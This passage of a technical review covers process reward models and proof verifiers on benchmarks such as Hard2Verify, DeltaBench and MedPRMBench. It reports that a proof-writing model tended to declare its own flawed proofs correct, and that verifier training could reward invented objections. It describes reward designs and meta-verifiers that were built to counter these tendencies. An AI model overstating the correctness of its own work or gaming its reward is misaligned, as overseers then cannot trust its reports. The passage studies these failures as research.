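Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. The best took the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores, and caught 34% of reordered solutions and 19% of restated ones, with false alarms on 5% to 6% of unaltered solutions. It needs the original solution's score for comparison, which a user who has only the altered version doesn't know. Another defence rejected scores outside the range seen on ordinary solutions, but it caught no altered solutions because their scores fell within that range.

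### Guiding models that reason at length

Reasoning models naturally write in an unfamiliar form, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it, then go back and try another. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether a PRM can guide them. At each step, the model wrote five possible continuations, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, first without the PRM and then with it. The first four models are ordinary mathematical models, and the last three are reasoning models.

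| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

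Guidance improved all twelve results of the ordinary models, in some cases by more than 70% of the starting figure. It lowered eight of the nine results of the reasoning models, by about one to five points. The ninth, the distilled Llama model's result on OlympiadBench, rose from 24% to 41.5%, which is higher than the 32% of problems the model solved when given four attempts. The paper describes reasoning models as consistently failing to benefit, so the 41.5% is either a misprint or an unexplained exception.

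Most of the losses are small. Qwen3's drop on MATH amounts to six problems out of 500, and it had little to gain, since four attempts solved only 75%. The Llama model is stronger evidence because good continuations were available: four attempts would have raised its MATH score from 54% to 65%, but the PRM's choices lowered it to 49.4%.

The way the experiment divided the text into steps may have contributed. A step ended at each blank line, so a step in a reasoning model's output can be a remark like "Wait, is that correct?", which contains no mathematics to score. If the PRM scores a continuation that keeps going higher than one that stops to check, its guidance removes the checks the model relies on. Dontsov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

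The researchers instead examined the PRM's internal values. The PRM processes text in 28 successive layers. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the PRM's final score from that layer's values, using 12,000 steps from each generating model. For ordinary solutions, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and probes succeeded only in the second half of the network. For solutions from reasoning models, the probes already explained over 60% of the variation in scores at the second layer.

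Early layers mostly hold information about individual words and symbols, so Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM scores long reasoning by its surface features. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. If many steps are short remarks and the PRM gives all of them similar scores, an early layer could predict those scores from the wording, even if the PRM checked the remaining steps properly.

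In a second analysis, the researchers broke the values at layer 15 down into 32,768 features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. They found 50 that were reliably more active on the output of reasoning models. Ten of these responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical prose, and 40 to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details. Features of style were likely to turn up, because the researchers selected features that were more active on one kind of text than the other, without considering their effect on the score.

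Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, held the problems constant and varied the form. Reasoning models usually write a long, loosely organised train of thought and then a tidy solution. The 72B version of Qwen's PRM scored both parts of two such models' answers to 1,000 problems. Its scores for the two models largely overlapped on the trains of thought but were further apart on the tidy solutions. The same PRM also picked slightly better training examples for a smaller model when it read only the tidy solutions, though the advantage on one exam was a single question out of 30. The results show that the form of the text affects the scores, but a clearer separation between two models doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate.

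### Errors that the model takes back

Suppose a model works on the problem of Ana's change and writes:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = £14.
2. So she gets £6 back.
3. Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, so she gets £8 back.

A reasoning chain can make an error in step 1, build on it in step 2, and retract both steps in step 3. A verifier should flag step 1 if its task is to find the first error, but accept the chain if its task is to decide whether to trust the answer. Giving each step one score and using the lowest as the chain's score can't serve both tasks, because a low score for step 1 also rejects the chain.

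Such corrections are common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks per chain in the middle of the reasoning and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a check in the middle led to a correction, the new statement was more likely to be right than the one it replaced. *First Try Matters* (2025) casts more doubt on reflection as a way to correct errors, but it examined only what models write after reaching a first answer, when much of the useful correcting may already have happened.

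Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how PRMs handle errors that the model later corrects. They collected one set of solutions in which every step was correct and another in which the model made a mistake and then repaired it. All the solutions had correct final answers. Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork's PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd accepted 79% and 27%.

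Some verifiers very often reject solutions for errors that the model later corrected. A PRM that marks the false step in such a solution has found a real error, so whether this is a fault depends on how the mark is used. It does harm when a system discards a solution whose remaining reasoning is sound.

This happens partly because training labels often stop at the first error. Yang and colleagues also labelled the later steps, marking a step wrong if it builds on an error and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. In Ana's case, steps 1 and 2 are wrong and step 3 is correct. They used a reasoning model to produce the labels because ordinary models applied the rules poorly. Human checkers agreed with 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1 and 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

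On 800 long solutions, about 15% of the steps that the resulting PRM accepted were wrong, compared with 37% for Qwen's PRM. The new PRM was also stricter, accepting 81% of correct steps, compared with 97% for Qwen's. The new PRM had an advantage because the test followed the same rules as its training data, and o1 helped label both.

Two other methods deal with corrections more directly. *ExComm* (2026) has a critic report where an error occurs and, separately, whether later steps recover from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) changes the labels that come from sampled continuations by counting a continuation as a failure if it reaches the right answer only by explicitly correcting the step being judged. In Ana's case, three of the eight continuations succeeded by redoing the multiplication, so the label for "4 × 3 = 14" would fall from 3/8 to 0 if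 the language model that checks for corrections detected all three.

### Finding errors in long chains

Long reasoning poses other difficulties besides withdrawn errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 long chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains come from three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. On average, a chain has over 4,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 16 sections, each covering one subtask. Human annotators marked whether each section contained errors, whether it was useful, and whether any reflection in it was correct. About two thirds of the reflections were useless.

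The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, flagged 57% of the wrong sections, and 37% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 40.8. The best PRM, Qwen's 7B model, reached 29.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had led the critics on ProcessBench, scored only 19.9. The two benchmarks use different measures, but o1-mini's fall to near the bottom of the critics suggests that skill at checking short, tidy solutions transfers poorly to this benchmark. All these models are now outdated, and current critics would probably do much better.

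Critics did worse as chains grew longer, while PRMs, which score one section after another, stayed at about the same low level. Both found calculation errors more easily than strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Reasoning models were worse at judging their own chains than those of other models, and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own chains.

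The PRM results depend partly on the threshold. A section was flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset, however many errors its chain contained. Ranking the sections within each chain requires no threshold. The lowest-scoring section was wrong in 49% of chains for Qwen's 7B PRM, but in only 9% for the weakest PRM. DeltaBench doesn't report separate results for errors that the model later withdrew, so it can't show how many of the flagged sections contained such errors.

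### Scores that include their own uncertainty

A PRM that can't judge every text equally well could at least indicate which of its scores are unreliable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM called BetaPRM to do this. For each step, it estimates μ, the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer from there, and κ, which is larger when the evidence for that estimate is stronger.

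The training data record how many of 16 sampled continuations from each step succeeded. If the true chance is 75%, then 12 successes are the most likely result, but a repeat could easily produce 10 or 14. An ordinary PRM learns to output 12/16 as if it were exact. BetaPRM learns a range of plausible chances under which the observed count is likely, and the range can be narrow or wide. Its width, the standard deviation, is

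σ = √(μ × (1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

and the adjusted step score is

r = μ − λσ

where the user chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and two steps both have μ = 0.8. If κ is 3 for the first, σ is √(0.16 ÷ 4) = 0.2, and its score falls to 0.6. If κ is 63 for the second, σ is √(0.16 ÷ 64) = 0.05, and its score falls only to 0.75. A third step with μ = 0.7 and κ = 83 gets 0.65, so it now ranks above the first, although its unadjusted score was lower.

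BetaPRM's uncertainty estimate concerns the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. The model also learns κ from its training solutions, so κ won't necessarily be low for reasoning in an unfamiliar form. Li and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with images, not on reordered solutions or the long chains of reasoning models.

When choosing among 16 answers, BetaPRM picked a correct one more often than an ordinary PRM trained on the same data, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the base model. For this test, it used a variant of the formula that penalises a solution for the share of its steps with a σ above a set limit. The two were about equally good at finding wrong steps. On a benchmark with human step labels, they were level with one base model, BetaPRM was slightly ahead with two, and the ordinary PRM was slightly ahead with one.

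The uncertainty was more useful for deciding when to stop. The system writes a few answers at first, rather than all 16, and compares the best with the others. Suppose the best scores 0.75 and the runner-up 0.60. If both scores have a margin of error of 0.05, the best is at least 0.70 and the runner-up at most 0.65, so the system stops. With margins of 0.10, the ranges overlap, so the system returns to a doubtful step in a competing answer and writes a new continuation from there. With two base models, this reduced the amount of generated text by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy on all four benchmarks.

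Li and colleagues also ran the procedure with an ordinary PRM, using √(μ × (1 − μ)) as a stand-in for σ. This gives the same uncertainty to any two steps with the same score, so it can't distinguish a well-supported 0.8 from a doubtful one. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower in all eight comparisons.

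## Hard2Verify: checking proofs written by leading models

Most mathematical solutions in the earlier benchmarks end in a number, so a program can check the answer without reading the steps. A proof has no final number to check and is right only if every step holds, so someone has to check them all. Pandit and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test whether verifiers can do this, and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. Hard2Verify has open-ended problems, with no short answer to compare, in 78.5% of its items, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

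### Two hundred solutions and a strict rule

The 80 problems all became public in 2024 or 2025. They come from ten sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. After the team dropped solutions with unusable output or a few very long steps, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained.

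Fifty-two annotators graded the steps, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had access to the official solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and review took about another hour. Annotators could also consult language models, which may have biased some labels towards the verdicts such models tend to give.

A step counts as correct only if it is true and properly justified. If it applies a known theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold. A step that rests on an earlier error counts as wrong, even if its own logic is sound. The annotators' guidelines give the example of a solution that says 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 and gets 8. Both steps count as wrong, although 3 + 5 is 8. Pandit and colleagues took their rule from olympiad marking, where only a complete proof earns full points.

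Under this rule, one early mistake can make the rest of a proof count as incorrect. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are free of errors. The step scores can also count one mistake several times, because a verifier that detects an early error can flag the steps that depend on it without finding anything new, but may misjudge all of them if it misses that error.

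### Weak verifiers pass nearly every step

The team tested 23 critics and six PRMs. The table shows nine of them. The first two columns give percentages for single steps, and the last two give balanced F1.

| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | F1, all steps | F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
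| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 37.6 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The critics accept correct steps at similar rates and differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they catch. GPT-5 missed about 166 of the 780 wrong steps, and Llama 3.3 missed about 700. When asked to identify the first error, Llama 3.3 succeeded in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

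Plain accuracy would hide this. Since 58% of the steps are correct, a verifier that passes every step would score 58%. Llama's accuracy works out to 61%.

Qwen's 72B PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify at the same task of finding the first error. Harder mathematics probably explains most of the drop. Hard2Verify's standard is also stricter, since ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The rule about later steps can't explain the drop, because it doesn't affect where the first error is. The PRM's Hard2Verify score apparently comes from half the benchmark, since its percentages fit a test on 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions. On those figures, it accepted 10 of the sound solutions and found the first error in 23 of the flawed ones.

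One proof contains an error that a lenient verifier missed. In its attempt at problem A6 from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were equal for every x, which would mean their coefficients match, but it had proved the equality for only one input. Polynomials that are equal at one input can have different coefficients. For example, x² + 1 and 2x are both 2 when x is 1. The annotator noted that the equality "holds only at one point". ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, passed the step without mentioning the gap.

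To catch an error like this, the verifier has to compare what the earlier step established with what the later one needs. Checking for a false calculation won't reveal the error, because the equation is true where Gemini checked it and matching coefficients is a standard technique. PRMBench's missing conditions are hard to catch for the same reason.

The form of the request also affects scores, but not in the same direction for every model. Pandit and colleagues first asked models for the number of the first wrong step, then asked them to judge every step and took the first one judged wrong as the answer. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that judging every step forces a closer reading, which helps only models capable of it.

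### Scores from 2026

*LeanPRM* introduced 4-billion-parameter verifiers trained on steps checked in Lean and compared them with commercial models from 2026. It reports balanced accuracy on whole solutions, where a solution is sound only if every step is sound.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, whole solutions |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 |
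| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 |
| 4B model trained on Lean labels | 72.8 |
| 4B model trained on PRM800K | 63.1 |
| 4B model without this training | 37.1 |

In the original study, GPT-5 scored 89.7 on this measure and the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 83.9. Taken at face value, the comparison implies that models got worse over a year, which is hard to believe. The two teams used different prompts, and with only 42 sound solutions, judging one more or one fewer of them correctly changes the score by 1.2 points. Some of the remaining disagreement may also be about how much justification a step needs. Whatever the cause, whole-solution scores on Hard2Verify no longer distinguish between the best models.

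Random guessing would score 50, so the untrained 4B model's 37.1 probably includes many responses in an unusable format, which counted as wrong. Comparing the model trained on Lean labels with the one trained on PRM800K is more informative, because both were trained to use the format. The Lean-trained model scored almost ten points higher.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested another set of recent models on more advanced material. Their verification test has 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The results show that large, recent models can also be lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% and rejected 49.0%.

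By contrast, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and accepted only 78.9% of the valid ones. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of the model's 95 wrongful rejections to excessive strictness. It treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as errors. They had chosen proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model disagreed, so all these percentages are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs.

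### Where the leniency comes from

A critic that passes a wrong step usually writes an explanation supporting it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong line instead of recalculating it, and passed the step. Explanations like this made the researchers suspect that the model was inclined towards a verdict before it began to explain.

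They looked for that inclination in the model's internal values at the blank line before each paragraph of its assessment. To isolate it, they had a verifier check flawed solutions 16 times each and kept those on which it sometimes passed the first wrong step and sometimes flagged it. Then they calculated

strictness direction = average values before a correct flag − average values before a miss

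Adding this direction to the model's values at every blank line made it stricter. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the best setting removed a third of the cases in which Qwen3-8B had passed a flawed solution as fully correct. A second direction, which points from false flags to correct acceptances, removed 56.5% of the cases in which it had rejected a correct solution. In the example above, the steered model did the algebra and gave x + 59.

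The experiment shows that values at the blank line influence the verdict. The explanation may also contribute to the verdict, because the changed values affect the explanation too, and the steered model found the error by calculating.

Pushing every assessment in the same direction only trades misses for false flags. The finished method, VerifySteer, therefore adds a small network that uses the model's internal values to estimate whether the solution is correct, and pushes towards strictness only when the solution is probably wrong. On first errors in Hard2Verify, the method raised the balanced F1 of FARE-20B, a model already trained for evaluation, from 41.5 to 51.1. The share of errors located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, so it still missed most of them. Part of the gain may come from the added network's estimate, since that network is in effect another verifier.

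### Longer thinking and repeated votes

Some models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1 on steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its starting score.

Pandit and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit from many short checks. They had gpt-oss-20B assess each solution up to 16 times at its lowest setting and took a majority vote on every step. The score hardly changed, which they attribute to proof checking being sequential, so that several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

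Another reason is arithmetic. Suppose a lenient verifier has a 30% chance of flagging a particular wrong step each time it checks. A majority of five independent checks will flag the step only 16% of the time, because most of the checks will usually miss it. If the same verifier flags a particular correct step 5% of the time, the majority will flag it about 0.1% of the time. Voting should therefore reduce false flags but do little to reduce misses.

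Zhou and colleagues found this pattern on Hard2Verify. With eight votes, the share of sound solutions that FARE-20B accepted rose from 76.2% to 87.3%, but the share of first errors it located went from 28.5% to 28.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the share of sound solutions accepted rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, and the share of first errors located went from 18.0% to 18.8%.

The opposite rule, known as pessimistic verification, accepts a proof only if every check accepts it. In the example, at least one of five checks would flag the wrong step 83% of the time, but at least one would also flag the correct step 23% of the time. Kong and colleagues used eight checks with a verifier they had trained on expert annotations. On 94 held-out proofs, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

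That loss is surprisingly small, since only about 19% of the valid proofs would have passed all eight checks if the checks had erred independently. The verifier evidently rejects mostly the same valid proofs each time, so extra checks wrongly reject few additional ones.

### Models judging their own proofs

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and also served as verifiers, so the benchmark shows how each model grades its own work. Gemini passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes were apparently harder for any verifier to spot. The study doesn't separate this effect from a bias by Gemini towards its own writing.

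As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost everything as correct, regardless of which model wrote it. It was also the weakest author, and all three verifiers caught its mistakes most easily. Mistakes by the stronger models were harder to catch, which is a problem for using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler form of the problem, which they found while training a model to write proofs. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. Any verifier trained on similar text may share the model's misconceptions, but a model assessing its own proof has also just argued for the proof's conclusion.

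### Is checking easier than proving?

People often assume that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and the usefulness of verifiers partly depends on this. If this holds, a model can help supervise others that are better at mathematics than it is. Pandit and colleagues tested the assumption on the three models that wrote the proofs. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right in its solution with the share it judged correctly when verifying that solution. The second share was nearly always higher, which they consider grounds for some optimism.

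The comparison sets a low bar. If p is the share of correct steps in a solution, and A and R are again correct-step acceptance and error recall, then

share of right verdicts = p × A + (1 − p) × R

A verifier that passes every step without checking it has A = 1 and R = 0, so it scores exactly p. To score higher than p, a verifier must flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama 3.3 flagged about 79 wrong steps and 17 correct ones in the whole benchmark, so it scores above p despite missing nine tenths of the errors.

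A fairer test would compare proving and checking on the same problems and look at valid and invalid proofs separately. Kong and colleagues did this with 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs. The table shows five of the models they tested. A rejection counts only if the verifier's reasons agree with the experts'.

| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
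| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Across all 11 entries, the rank correlation between proving ability and rejecting invalid proofs was 0.78. The correlation between proving ability and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some of the best provers rejected many valid proofs. With only 11 entries, two of them the same model at different settings, these estimates are imprecise. They do agree with the pattern in Hard2Verify, where the critics that caught the fewest errors were roughly those weakest at mathematics.

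The table gives little support to the idea that checking is generally easy. GPT-5.5 proved 62% of the problems but gave a correct and well-founded verdict on only 53% of the valid proofs and 64% of the invalid ones. The proving and checking percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model can't prove a theorem by guessing, whereas a verifier that accepts everything gets full marks on the valid proofs. The team had also picked proofs that were hard to judge. However, gpt-oss-120b proved almost nothing yet found the real flaw in about a third of the invalid proofs, so a model can catch some mistakes in proofs it couldn't have written.

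Getting better at solving problems does not by itself make a model better at checking proofs. *LeanPRM* trained a copy of its 4B model only to reach correct final answers. The copy's success rate on its validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify fell from 37.1 to 33.6. The same amount of training on checking proofs produced a balanced accuracy of 72.8.

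### Rewriting a proof into blocks

A long proof makes a verifier keep many earlier claims in view at once, and in the polynomial example the mistake lay in the distance between two of them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, shorten that distance by rewriting the proof before they check it. The method uses an ordinary language model throughout:

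1. The model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks in plain language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them.
2. It compares the blocks with the original and corrects any that have changed the meaning.
3. It checks each block separately, on the assumption that the other blocks it cites are correct.
4. A final call reviews the objections, discards those that are trivial or come from the rewriting, and assigns the rest to steps of the original proof.

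The researchers demonstrate the method on a flawed solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early part of the proof establishes that a set S can't contain both a number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it has members of both signs but doesn't contain the opposite of either. The rewritten proof places the exact earlier claim next to the argument that relies on it, and the verifier flagged the lemma.

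On Hard2Verify, the team compared this block method with a direct check, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. They ran each method eight times and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. Both methods caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. When judging only whether a proof contained any error, the block method caught more of the flawed proofs, but its flags weren't consistently more reliable than the direct check's.

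The team also tested the method with parts removed. Without the final review, it did worse than the direct check, so the separate block checks must produce many false objections. Skipping the comparison with the original reduced accuracy only slightly and saved about a quarter of the computation. When the researchers kept the original steps and checked each in a separate call with the full solution as context, the verifier flagged too few errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many errors as one direct check, so splitting the work is evidently not enough without the rewriting.

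Gains were clearer on research mathematics. The team collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs, but the block method found more of them and raised fewer objections that matched no corrected error. Some of those objections may be right, because the authors may not have reported every mistake. A smaller set avoids this problem by using referees' reports on AI-written proofs of research problems. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method found 66% of the 24 errors in this set and one direct check found 54%, a difference of about three errors. The two methods' flags were equally reliable.

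If the model fills in a missing argument while rewriting a proof, the verifier will check a better proof than the original. The instructions forbid such repairs, and a comparison of the two versions is meant to catch them, but both safeguards depend on the same kind of model that overlooks gaps.

### Verifiers that invent objections

A verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues measured how often this happens by having another model compare each verifier's reasons with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave an adequate reason for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. This matters little to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but an author who follows the verifier's advice may repair the wrong step.

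Training can encourage this behaviour. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and give it a score, with 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, its reward depended on how close it came to an expert's score:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose step 4 of a proof contains a fatal error, and the expert gives the proof a score of 0. One analysis identifies the error in step 4 and gives a score of 0. Another invents an objection to step 2, which is sound, and also gives 0. Both receive the full reward of 1, so training does not favor the analysis that found the real error.

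To fix this, the team added a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the proof and the first verifier's analysis, and checks whether the objections are real and justify the score. The team trained it on analyses that experts had rated. They multiply the reward by its rating, which is also between 0 and 1. If it rates the first analysis 1 and the second 0, the invented objection receives no reward.

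The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise could come from wrong analyses that it rated highly. Kong and colleagues saw more accurate verdicts in a similar experiment. Their verifier rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs when its reward covered its reasons and 67.3% when the reward covered only the verdict, but the difference is too small to establish with 94 test proofs.

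DeepSeek used the verifier to train the model that wrote the proofs, and here it addressed the problem of self-judgment directly. The model had to assess each of its own proofs, and its reward was

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A worthless proof scores 0 if it is presented as perfect and 0.24 if it comes with an accurate account of its flaws. A sound proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The scoring therefore favors admitting a flaw over hiding it, and favors fixing it most.

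As the proofs got better, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the objections it raised. A proof received a low score if enough analyses gave it that score and the meta-verifier confirmed their objections. It received full marks if no objection was confirmed. In spot checks, the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a flawed proof is still labelled correct if every analysis misses its errors.

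The finished model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. For each problem, the system improved a pool of candidate proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 of its checks. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64, and for most of the others the model identified the real gaps in its own proofs. The verifier works well enough to guide a search at this level, but these results don't measure how often it passes a flawed proof.

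### What a proof assistant settles

Sixty-four checks by a language model can all miss the same error. A proof assistant such as Lean rules out errors in a proof's inferences, because a program accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules. Shao and colleagues describe correctness as guaranteed once a proof compiles. But someone must first translate the statement and proof into Lean's formal language, and Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries don't yet cover all of modern mathematics.

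Lean's acceptance of a proof is a more reliable label than its rejection. *LeanPRM* had Claude models write proofs in prose with a formal counterpart for every step, and used Lean's verdicts to label the prose. Claude Opus 5 then judged a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs that Lean had accepted, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong. Often the mathematics was sound, and the formal step had failed because the model that wrote it rewrote an equation in the wrong direction or relied on an automatic tactic that couldn't prove the step.

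The researchers removed the kinds of failure that were mostly formal, which made up over a third of the total. In the two largest remaining kinds, the judge still considered 26 of 60 flagged steps sound. The judge, a language model, may have missed some errors, but a good part of the "wrong" labels in the training data were probably given to sound steps.

Lean also checks only the formal text. If a prose proof comes with a formal version, someone has to confirm that the two make the same argument. *LeanPRM* used a model for this and discarded pairs that the model judged to differ. The model can misjudge a pair, so a formal version that passes Lean does not guarantee that the prose proof is correct.

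Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose Ana has a £10 note and wants to buy four pens that cost £12 in total, and someone formalises her change as 10 − 12 in the natural numbers. Lean defines the result as 0 because there are no negative natural numbers, so it will accept a proof that Ana gets no change, when in fact she can't afford the pens. Every inference in the proof is valid, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the formula with the situation.

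Lean also cannot check facts about the world, because they enter a formal proof as assumptions. It can verify that Mozart was alive in 1789 given that he was born in 1756 and died in 1791, but it would also accept the proof if the author mistakenly entered 1765 as his year of birth.

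## MedPRMBench: clinical facts and missing steps

A careful reader can find most errors in a mathematical proof by working through it, but a clinical reasoning chain also depends on facts about medicine and the patient. It can also go wrong if the writer skips a check, such as asking about allergies before prescribing a drug. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng and colleagues test whether verifiers catch such errors. The October 2026 version has 6,500 test questions, each with one sound and one flawed chain, and 113,910 labelled steps.

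### Building errors into medical reasoning

The questions come from seven medical collections. The team kept only those that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly at least half the time. For 57% of the test questions, experts had written out the diagnostic reasoning in case reports. For the rest, a language model wrote a reasoning chain, which the team kept if it reached the right answer.

A language model then rewrote each chain to include errors of one to three types. It received a definition of each type, two worked examples and a suggested place for the error. A program then compared the two versions to identify which steps had changed. Nine of the 14 error types were taken or adapted from PRMBench. Flawed chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

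Many of the errors don't change the answer. In the paper's opening example, the chain includes an invented result for alpha-fetoprotein, a blood marker for certain tumours, and still ends in the right diagnosis. In another example, about a woman with long-standing jaw pain, the chain cites an X-ray showing a piece of tooth root left in her jaw. Her case mentions no such X-ray, but the chain still correctly concludes that her nerve pain comes from a foreign body.

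Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the items. For each item, one physician judged the original reasoning and the error labels, and a second checked the result. They found mistakes in 12.2% of the original chains. The rate was 17.7% for chains written by experts and 5.3% for those written by language models. When two physicians independently labelled the same 1,000 cases, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.69).

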